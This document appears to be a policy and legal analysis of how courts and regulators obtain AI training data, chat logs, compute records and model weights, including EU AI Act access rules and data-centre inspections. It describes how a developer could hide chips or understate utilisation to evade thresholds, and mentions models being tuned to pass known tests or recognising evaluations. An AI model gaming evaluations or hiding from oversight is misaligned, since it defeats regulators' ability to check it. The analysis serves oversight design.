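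Judges sometimes order companies to hand over training data, not just allow inspection. In *Tremblay*, the court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset, with security measures that the parties filed under seal, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Sterne Kessler suggests a cheaper alternative, in which the company computes a hash of every work in its dataset and the plaintiff looks for matches. This method would find only identical files.

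The terms for source code are stricter. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), drafted for the authors' cases, puts the code on a computer with no network connection. Only outside lawyers and up to three outside experts may see it, and they can print no more than 50 consecutive pages. It defines source code to include formulas and specifications that describe an algorithm in detail, but does not mention weights. Northfold could argue that its weights deserve at least as much protection. But no ordinary standalone computer could run a trillion-parameter model, so Northfold would have to disconnect a large server from its other systems.

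### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider (Wang 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). OpenAI then complained to District Judge Stein that the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified it (OpenAI 2025, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*).

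Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible, but the order also covered the deleted chats of people who had only asked about a rash, and the inference doesn't show how many users would delete chats because of infringement. A sample could help estimate that number. The court's *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* order required OpenAI to draw two random samples from the preserved chats of American users, covering one month.

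By October the news organisations had agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats, and Wang approved the agreement in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) advises other companies to propose narrower, more private arrangements themselves. Northfold, for example, might offer to keep a random one percent of its deleted chats before anyone demands all of them.

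### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI holds tens of billions of older chats in compressed storage and must decompress them before searching them. The news organisations first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million. The two sides agreed on 20 million, which the plaintiffs picked from a list that did not show the chats' contents.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs then disagreed over who would search the sample of conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' works, but the plaintiffs wanted the whole sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes OpenAI's offer as a change of position, but OpenAI denied ever agreeing to produce the whole sample.

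The sample had to be large because the plaintiffs were looking for something rare. They and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were specifically relevant to their works. In 20 million conversations, that would be

20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200 conversations, or

20,000,000 × 0.00006 = 1,200 conversations.

A sample of 20,000 conversations might easily contain no matches. With 200 matches, the typical random error is about 14 (the square root of 200), or 7%. That is accurate enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, but at least 19,998,800 of the conversations would probably have no specific connection to the plaintiffs' works.

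In a December 2025 brief, OpenAI (2025) said the order to produce the chat logs required one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal trial court had ever ordered. The users were not parties to the case and could not object. OpenAI's software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but not medical details, financial information or trading strategies. OpenAI also warned that people can sometimes work out who wrote anonymous text. In 2006, the internet company AOL published 650,000 users' searches without their names, and reporters at the Times identified one user from her searches.

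OpenAI proposed using search terms and matching word sequences to find chats that contained the plaintiffs' works. It would use classifiers to sort the remaining chats by topic, so that nobody outside the company had to read them. OpenAI relied on a 2010 ruling, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which a federal appeals court had faulted a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to relevant ones. It also pointed out that Wang had let the Times withhold its own logs of a tool built on OpenAI's models.

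Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He agreed that even chats unrelated to news were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. That defence relied partly on how widely people used ChatGPT for purposes other than news. The law firm Jones Walker says the logs could also show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the plaintiffs' work.

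Stein thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. He distinguished *Rajaratnam* because it involved secret and possibly illegal recordings, whereas ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications". He also found no rule requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

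Stein was right about relevance, since OpenAI could hardly rely on ChatGPT's other uses and also stop the plaintiffs from examining them. OpenAI's own search would also have missed paraphrases nobody had thought to look for. His point about users is weaker. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness has not agreed to tell a newspaper's lawyers, and a protective order only limits what those lawyers do with the information once they have it. The training-data protocol could have served as a compromise, with the plaintiffs running their own searches on OpenAI's computers.

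In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that they dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and articles. They could therefore contain a higher share of copied text. The parties still had to discuss privacy protections, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026).

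### An order that names weights

In California, Disney and other film studios have sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Midjourney wanted to know whether the studios trained similar tools, because this might show that the practice was normal in their industry. TagTeam's *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* quotes an order requiring the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" how they had developed or trained image and video generators intended for consumers and featuring the works in the case, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights".

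The order probably did not require anyone to hand over a weights file. In American discovery, "sufficient to show" usually lets a party choose documents that establish the facts instead of producing everything it has. A studio could perhaps comply by producing a technical report that describes the model. The judge also excluded tools that the studios did not intend for consumers, because those tools would reveal little about industry practice.

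In August 2026 Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin ordered statistical sampling of the enormous number of prompts and images that Midjourney's private subscribers had created. Twigger's *Verifiable Sampling for AI Prompts and Outputs* presents such sampling as an answer to requests that otherwise have no natural stopping point.

### Whether a model contains its training works

In November 2025, two European courts considered what weights contain. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that Stability had unlawfully imported the weights, which it called an "infringing copy" of its photographs.

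On 4 November the High Court rejected this claim. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under the copyright statute, according to Mondaq's *Getty Fails in the UK Courts in Its Secondary Copyright Infringement Claims*. But she held that "an infringing copy must be a copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright Infringement and AI*). Although training had exposed the weights to Getty's photographs, the finished model did not store or reproduce any of them.

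A week later, the regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The judges concluded that the lyrics were in the model, because the passages were too long and too close to the originals to be a coincidence. They considered it irrelevant that the weights held only numbers, as long as someone could get the lyrics back out. OpenAI invoked an exception for copies made to analyse text and data, but the court held that the exception did not cover lasting copies inside a model.

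The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that the statute did not require a copy. As Slaughter and May's *High Court Grants Getty Permission to Appeal Copyright Aspects* points out, it never argued that Stable Diffusion contained copies of its photographs. The models also differ. An early version of Stable Diffusion had about four gigabytes of weights and had trained on roughly two billion images, or about two bytes per image, so it could memorise only a few, mostly ones that appeared many times in the data. Popular lyrics are short and appear on hundreds of websites, so a language model can easily memorise them. Deciding whether Northfold's weights contain a particular work would therefore require considering the work and testing the model.

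Getty's appeal could still change English law. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal but refused Stability permission to challenge a separate trademark finding, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Tobitt (2025) quoted her view that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending, and there seems to have been no judgment by early December 2026. The Munich decision was also open to appeal.

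Even if Getty wins, the location of the weights may matter a lot. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights enter Britain only when someone downloads the model. Web users send their requests to servers abroad, so Stability would presumably not be importing anything. Northfold, which keeps its weights in Oregon, could make the same argument.

### Copies and records

None of this settles whether weights are a "record" that investigators can demand. Copyright claims depend on whether a file reproduces someone's creative work, while investigative powers depend on whether the file is the kind of thing officials may obtain, and usually on whether they need it. Northfold's scheduler log, for example, is a business record even though it reproduces no creative work. Weights that contained no copied text could still be "information" that the European Commission may request, and weights full of song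 lyrics might still not be "records related to the business" that its inspectors may copy.

American copyright law lets a judge impound infringing copies and, as a separate category, records of how they were made or sold. If an American court followed the Munich ruling, a plaintiff could try to have the weights impounded as an infringing copy, even if they were not a record of anything. The Times's original complaint went further and asked the court to order the models destroyed.

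However, the Munich court's reasoning could help investigators show that weights are relevant. If a model retains text from its training, the weights are evidence of what the company trained it on. Northfold could usually reply that the training data itself would be better evidence. But if Northfold had deleted the data, as Cambridge Analytica said it had, the model might be the best evidence left.

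### Safeguards regulators could borrow

In a secured room, officials could check the hash of Northfold's model, test the model on an isolated server, and leave with scores and notes but not the weights file. The number of the model's answers they took away would also need a limit, because someone with enough answers can train an imitation. Naming the officials in advance would let Northfold object if an outside expert among them worked for a competitor, but a judge should decide whether the objection was justified.

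Regulators should not copy every term of the litigation protocols. OpenAI can inspect the plaintiffs' software before installing it, which is reasonable when the plaintiffs are searching a fixed dataset. A company that saw a regulator's test software a week early could adjust the model to pass. An independent technician could check the software for security risks instead. The rule that the company may watch only for copying should also cover the server's own logs, which the European Commission can already make a company switch off during a model test. Officials should save their results on a separate machine so that the company cannot erase them by accident.

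Sampling would let officials study Northfold's evaluation data without taking all of it, as long as they chose the sample themselves. But it works poorly for rare failures. If a model had given dangerous help in 10 of 10,000 transcripts, a random sample of 500 would miss all 10 about 60% of the time. To find them, officials would have to search the full set on the company's or the cloud provider's computers.

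Some material would still be sensitive with names removed, such as the outside experts' test questions in Frankfurt or a transcript containing instructions for making a weapon. Officials could read such material in the secured room and take away only their findings, which would protect it better than the virtual data room in the *Meta* case.

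## Data-centre inspections as a check on compute records, 2023 to 2026

A secured room would let officials read Northfold's scheduler logs without taking them away, but the logs are only the company's own account of what its chips did. Someone could hide half of a training run by deleting half of the entries, and the rest of the log would look consistent. The cloud provider's invoices should reveal the gap, unless the provider is helping to hide it or Northfold rented its other chips from somebody else. Officials have to visit the data centre and count the chips to find out how many there are.

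Since 2023 several researchers have worked out how inspectors could check compute records by visiting data centres. Most had treaties between rival governments in mind. No such treaty exists for AI, but many of the methods would also suit an agency checking one company's records.

### Counting chips and operations

Suppose Northfold reports that it trained its model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Northfold reports that its chips averaged 40% of their top speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

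20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ in California's law and several federal bills. If Northfold had really used 36,000 chips, the total would be

36,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The company would avoid the American rules by leaving 16,000 chips out of its report. It would have to report no more than about 3,200 chips to avoid the European rules too.

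Inspectors could expose the unlisted chips by picking chips in the server rooms at random and looking up their serial numbers on the provider's list. With 16,000 of the 36,000 chips unlisted, the chance that ten random picks would all be on the list is (20 ÷ 36)¹⁰, or about 0.3%. If inspectors instead started from the list and looked for each of its 20,000 chips, they would find them all and learn nothing about the others.

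Electricity use is harder to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. A cluster of 20,000 chips therefore needs about 28 megawatts, and one of 36,000 about 50. The power company's meter readings would show the difference even if inspectors came months after the training run, when the operator might already have moved the extra chips.

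The network layout shows which chips could have worked together, because chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly. If the provider said the other 16,000 chips had served a different customer, but one high-speed network connected all 36,000, inspectors would have a reason to ask for that customer's records. The shared network would not prove the provider's statement false, since a provider may connect its chips this way to rent them out in any combination.

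None of this would catch a company that lied about speed. If Northfold reported all 36,000 chips but claimed that they had averaged 35% of their peak speed instead of 40%, its reported total would fall to 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold, and the chip count would still match its records. Busier chips draw more power, but a difference of five percentage points is probably too small to see on a building's meter. Inspectors would have to examine the logs of training speed or repeat part of the training.

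### Proposals and how ready they are

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, described a system in which operators register the identifier and location of every advanced AI chip. Inspectors would choose a random sample of the registered chips and ask to see them. They would also search for unlisted chips, including in rooms that supposedly contained none, and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips around ahead of them.

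The size of the sample depends on how many missing chips would matter. If 200 of 20,000 registered chips had gone elsewhere, inspectors would have to check about 230 for a 90% chance of noticing:

1 − 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, AI inspections would face problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. That preparation is demanding, since it includes inventing ways to check chips without exposing what is on them.

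Wasil and colleagues also proposed that inspectors read logs of chip activity, add up the site's computing power and look for tampering. They thought the expertise already existed but that nobody had settled what standards a data centre should have to meet. They expected cheaters to hide hardware and falsify the logs.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates counting chips and checking their identifiers as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. It gives the same rating to joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, which would stop chips from disappearing between visits but could take up to two years to prepare. It gives a less optimistic assessment of efforts to show that known chips did not take part in a large training run.

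Its main approach to that problem is compute accounting, in which the operator explains what its chips were doing and inspectors check whether the hours match the total available. Over 90 days, 36,000 chips provide about 77.8 million chip-hours. Northfold's declared run on 20,000 chips would account for 43.2 million of them. The provider would have to explain the other 34.6 million, which are enough for 5 × 10²⁵ operations at the same speed.

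Inspectors could check an explanation by repeating part of the training. They could load an intermediate copy of the model that the developer saved, run the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Faking a convincing series of copies is supposed to take a great deal of computation, though nobody has proved that it must. A series of intermediate copies could support or contradict the scheduler log, which the finished weights could not. But the method also gives inspectors a reason to want the weights, and both sides would need to trust the computers that repeat the training.

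*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check large-scale computing. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

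*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms, of which these bear most directly on a compute record:

| Mechanism | What it could show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Chip-hours each customer used | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are on site | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing took place | Currently deployable for rough estimates |
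| Repeating parts of the training | Whether the declared work took place | Requires research and development |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | Requires research and development |

The ratings come from published research, not from trials. Power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation, and the paper found no study of how often it would raise false alarms. Built-in meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. For now, inspectors could probably find extra chips in a building they knew about, but would have trouble proving what the chips had been used for.

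### Precedents from arms control

Most countries declare what nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declarations. They also put numbered seals on containers and equipment, so that inspectors returning months later can tell whether anyone has opened them. By Baker's count, the agency checks about 25,000 seals a year. Seals on server racks would save inspectors from recounting every chip, but technicians often open racks to replace failed parts, so someone would have to record and explain each broken seal.

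New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* recounts that negotiators even specified the inspectors' equipment, including flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". Inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning how the warheads worked, so the host opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over what was inside that left the shapes visible.

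Arms controllers call this kind of arrangement *managed access*. The host hides unrelated secrets but lets inspectors see enough to answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists several ways to do this, such as covering equipment, logging off computers, and letting inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter.

Managed access would work well for counting chips. The provider could turn off the screens and cover its customers' names while leaving the serial numbers visible. It would work less well for logs, because inspectors can't easily tell whether a log was edited to protect secrets or to deceive them. As a compromise, Northfold could let inspectors pick a few blacked-out entries at random and read them in full.

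New START also shows the risk of relying on the host's cooperation. The United States and Russia stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in 2022, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A domestic agency inspecting a company is in a better position because the company can't withdraw from the law.

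### Treaty inspectors and American warrants

The Fourth Amendment still applies when a treaty inspector visits a private American company. Congress provided for this in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now part of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. American officials accompany inspectors from the international body that enforces the convention. The government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant, and the standard for obtaining one depends on the type of inspection.

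For a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant, which *Barlow's* allows without evidence of a violation. The judge must issue one promptly if the government's sworn statement shows that the convention requires the plant to report data, that the inspectors will check those reports, and that they chose the plant by the convention's procedures. For some plants, the procedure is a weighted random draw. The statement must also list the areas and documents to be searched and the times of the visit. For lower-risk plants, it must show that the visit would not bring the year's national total of routine inspections above 20. The company normally has no part in the hearing.

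A *challenge inspection* takes place when another country alleges a violation. If the owner refuses, the US government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, and must show the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons. This protects companies from accusations fabricated by a rival government. But a rival's best evidence may come from spies, and the rival may give up the inspection rather than reveal them to an American court. No country seems to have requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so nobody knows how the procedure would work in practice.

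The President can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives countries no such right. The same exception under an AI treaty could defeat the purpose of inspections, because a president could plausibly claim that inspecting any large AI data centre in the country may threaten national security.

The routine procedure would suit regular visits to count chips, but Congress could not copy the Act's list of what inspectors may see unchanged. Under the Act, inspectors can't examine financial, pricing or research data unless the convention requires it. Northfold's invoices are financial data, and its training logs are arguably research data, so the same list in an AI law could exclude most of the compute record. The law would have to expressly allow inspectors to see invoices and training logs.

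The Act's rules on chemical samples would be more useful. The plant decides who takes a sample, and nobody may send it to a laboratory outside the United States. An AI law could similarly let Northfold's staff load the intermediate weights for a rerun of part of the training and forbid anyone to take them out of the building. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* also lets an agreement about a particular facility replace the standard procedure. Northfold's cloud provider could use such an agreement to settle in advance which rooms inspectors may enter and how it will hide other customers' information.

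### Objections to inspections

The most serious risk to the company is that inspectors could steal its weights or help someone else steal them. Counting chips and reading a power meter create little danger because nobody has to log in to anything. The danger grows when inspectors ask for code and intermediate weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that governments may one day guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. A sensible inspection would start with the chips and the meter, and repeat parts of the training only if the figures don't match.

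Other customers have a separate complaint, because the provider in the example has to explain 34.6 million chip-hours that may belong to companies nobody suspects of anything. The provider could give inspectors a total for each customer without names and let them check a few at random. Even then, the Stored Communications Act might keep an American agency from seeing the detailed records behind those totals.

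Inspections also interrupt work. Baker assumed, pessimistically, that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, inspecting a sample of 230 chips would lose 23,000 chip-days, or about 0.3% of the annual capacity of a 20,000-chip cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, the lost time would be worth $1.1 million, which is a lot for an inspection but very little compared with the cost of the cluster.

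Having enough inspectors is a problem mainly for a worldwide system. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. In 2023 Baker found estimates ranging from 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the world, only some of which had advanced AI chips, so an agency the size of the IAEA could probably visit them all. An American agency would have far fewer to visit. It might struggle more to hire people who can tell when a scheduler log looks wrong, because AI companies want the same people and pay them better.

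Undeclared sites are the hardest problem. Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on facilities that countries had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Many countries later agreed to give inspectors wider access, but the agency still depends heavily on tips. Baker found that intelligence agencies had led the IAEA to secret nuclear facilities in three of the four countries he studied where it had investigated such sites.

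Secret data centres may be even harder to find. Chips give off no radiation, and satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Tracking would help less with the millions of chips companies have already bought.

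A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud providers, so that no single provider saw enough computing to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Northfold's model is a hundred times larger, and it is unclear whether the technique can be used to train the most advanced models. If it can, inspectors who visited only the largest data centres would miss a growing share of training.

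An American agency looking for Northfold's 16,000 missing chips would have some advantages over a treaty inspector. It could demand delivery records from the chip seller and billing records from other cloud providers, as far as the law allows. It could also pay for information. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who shared $83 million for exposing how the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Engineers, technicians and accountants would all have to keep quiet for a cluster that large to stay secret, and a reward of that size would give each of them a strong reason to report it.

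## European Union access to general-purpose AI models, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to record how much computing they used to train a *general-purpose AI model* and lets officials test the model. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

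Officials cannot enter a company's premises under the document demand in Article 91 or the access order in Article 92, and the inspection power in Article 75a is for AI systems. If Northfold refused to give access to its model, the Commission could fine it, but officials could not use these articles to enter its Dublin office and take an engineer's laptop.

### The records a company must have

Article 53 requires developers to draw up technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the AI Office on request, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, the number of parameters, the origin of the training data, the compute and time used for training, and the energy consumed.

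Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Northfold's declared run of 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations is above the threshold, so the company would have to test its model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and document the tests. It would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Annex XI requires a detailed description of the tests and their results, but not the full transcripts.

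The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties, makes the records more precise. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed it, according to Christoph, while Meta declined, as PPC Land (2026) noted. Signatories record their total operations to two significant figures and their chip-days to one. Northfold's 20,000 chips running for 90 days come to 1.8 million chip-days, which it would round to 2 million. An official could use that figure to check the total:

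2,000,000 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.40 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Given the rounding, that is close enough to 6.2 × 10²⁵. But a company hiding 16,000 chips would leave them out of both figures, so the two would still agree.

Signatories must keep old versions of this documentation until ten years after the model's release. Developers of models with systemic risk also keep descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years, and records of serious incidents for at least five. They must report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it, even if nobody has misused them yet.

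None of these rules expressly requires a company to keep its scheduler logs. Northfold could calculate its total, file the summary and let its servers erase the logs a month later. The AI Office could then read the summary for ten years without being able to check it.

Article 54 requires a developer based outside the Union to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. If Northfold's Dublin subsidiary were its representative, officials could get the compute total from Dublin, but the supporting logs would remain in Oregon.

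### Requests for documents

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls informal technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. If Northfold's figures for chips, days and operations were inconsistent, the Commission could easily justify a request for the scheduler logs. *Orkem*, the 1989 ruling that companies need not admit an infringement, presumably applies here too, so Northfold would have to supply the logs but not admit falsifying the total.

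For compute records, Article 91 is narrower than the competition power in two ways. It covers only the developer, so the Commission could use it to get Northfold's own invoices and usage records, but not the chip inventory from Northfold's cloud provider. It also doesn't let the Commission order a company to preserve data, as the Digital Services Act let it do with X.

It is doubtful that the Commission could use Article 91 to demand the weights. A weights file is "information" in a broad sense, but Article 92 deals specifically with access to models and sets its own conditions. Northfold could argue that the Commission cannot avoid those conditions by calling the model a document.

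The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two groups. One concerned security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

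Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may ignore simple requests about AI systems, as they may in competition cases. But Article 91 makes no exception for simple requests about models. The developer "shall supply the information requested", and a company that ignored a letter because of its title would risk a fine under the Act.

### Orders for access to a model

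The European Commission's text of Article 92 requires officials to try documents before seeking access to a model when they are checking whether a developer complies with the AI Act. It doesn't require this when they are investigating a systemic risk, for instance after the Act's scientific panel has raised an alert. Industry groups often describe access as a last resort, but the article supports that description only for compliance checks.

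Commission Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the detailed procedure for access. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the means, components, conditions and deadline for access. The decision can also set minimum speeds, so that a company can't comply by giving officials a model that responds too slowly to be useful.

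Article 2 of the regulation lists access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as access to "inspect and modify the system state" while officials interact with the model. A language model calculates billions of intermediate numbers to produce each word. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in those numbers that appears when the model treats a question as a test, then suppress the pattern and see whether the answer changes.

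Article 2 also mentions "all levels of access granted to employees". At Northfold, a few researchers might use a version of the model that has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Uuk (2026) wrote *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. He wanted the regulation to cover such versions expressly, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. The Commission did not add this wording, but employee-level access would normally include those versions.

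The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Article 3, it must consider whether an expert has shared owners, staff or resources with any AI company, or has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and follow security procedures. Northfold could object that an expert was not independent or competent, but the Commission need not pause the evaluation while it considers the objection, so the expert may already be examining the weights. The Commission may dismiss the expert if Northfold's evidence meets the demanding standard of proving the point "manifestly and unequivocally".

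### Changes from the draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and invited comments. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | May include every level that employees have | May include those levels "but is not limited to" them |
| Logging of the Commission's access | Company may have to "disable and remove" it | Company may have to "disable" it |
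| Objections to an expert | No formal procedure | Company may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Compulsory declaration |
| Live data sent through APIs | Commission decides the method | Commission decides, but may first invite proposals |
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Examples of grounds, in an open list |

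Most of the changes help companies, but the Commission's power of access grew slightly. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, had singled out employee-level access as a "dangerous precedent" in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Commission kept the reference to employee-level access and made clear that access could go further.

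Companies can cite in court the requirement that access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". According to PPC Land, the business association AI & Partners had proposed the stricter words "necessary and proportionate". Judges would probably apply a proportionality test anyway, since EU institutions must always act proportionately.

### A copy of the weights or use on the company's machines

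"Access to model weights" could mean that Northfold sends a two-terabyte file to Brussels, or that experts work with it on Northfold's servers. The regulation doesn't specify which, and the EU courts do not seem to have considered the question.

Several provisions make more sense if the model weights stay where they are. The Commission can set minimum speeds for the model and have the company's logging switched off, but it would need neither power if it ran its own copy. The argument about Article 72 of the Digital Services Act also applies here, because the regulation provides for access and does not mention copies. Article 7 of the regulation mentions source code, but not weights, among the material a company may submit when it answers the Commission's findings.

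The Commission could reply that some of Northfold's engineers can copy the weights, so employee-level access includes copying. It could add that companies must not impose technical constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not depend on companies' claims. Officials could connect such an environment to a company's server or load a copy of the model into it. The Commission has not said publicly which it intends.

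"Access" is better read as use of the model on the company's machines than as a right to a copy. Article 78 of the AI Act lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary", and officials can carry out nearly any test on an isolated server at Northfold. They could retrain a temporary copy there to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The Commission's best reason to demand its own copy would be evidence that Northfold had swapped models during an earlier test. Even then, a hash of the file and a server set up by the Commission's technicians would solve most of the problem.

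Sending the weights would be technically simple. Article 14 of the regulation requires companies to send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, or to deliver them by hand in exceptional circumstances. These rules for correspondence cover viruses, unreadable files and acknowledgements of receipt, but don't specify how the Commission should encrypt or store a model. Northfold could sue the Union for damages if a copy leaked from the Commission, but it would have to prove a serious breach of the law.

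### Whether "source code" supports the longer list

Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, infrastructure or employees. The Commission added those in the implementing regulation. The Court of Justice has held that an implementing measure may supply detail but may not amend or supplement the law it implements.

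CCIA Europe argued that the list went well beyond Article 92, but it quoted the article only as far as "technical means and tools" and left out the reference to source code. This omission makes the Commission's list seem to go further beyond the article than it does. The inclusion of source code shows that legislators expected officials to see some of a developer's most closely guarded material.

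The Commission can base a demand for weights on the article's provision of access to "the general-purpose AI model", because the weights are most of what the model consists of. Without them, Northfold's code would produce gibberish. The reference to source code would be a weak basis on its own, since weights are not code, but the word "including" shows that source code is one example of a wider category.

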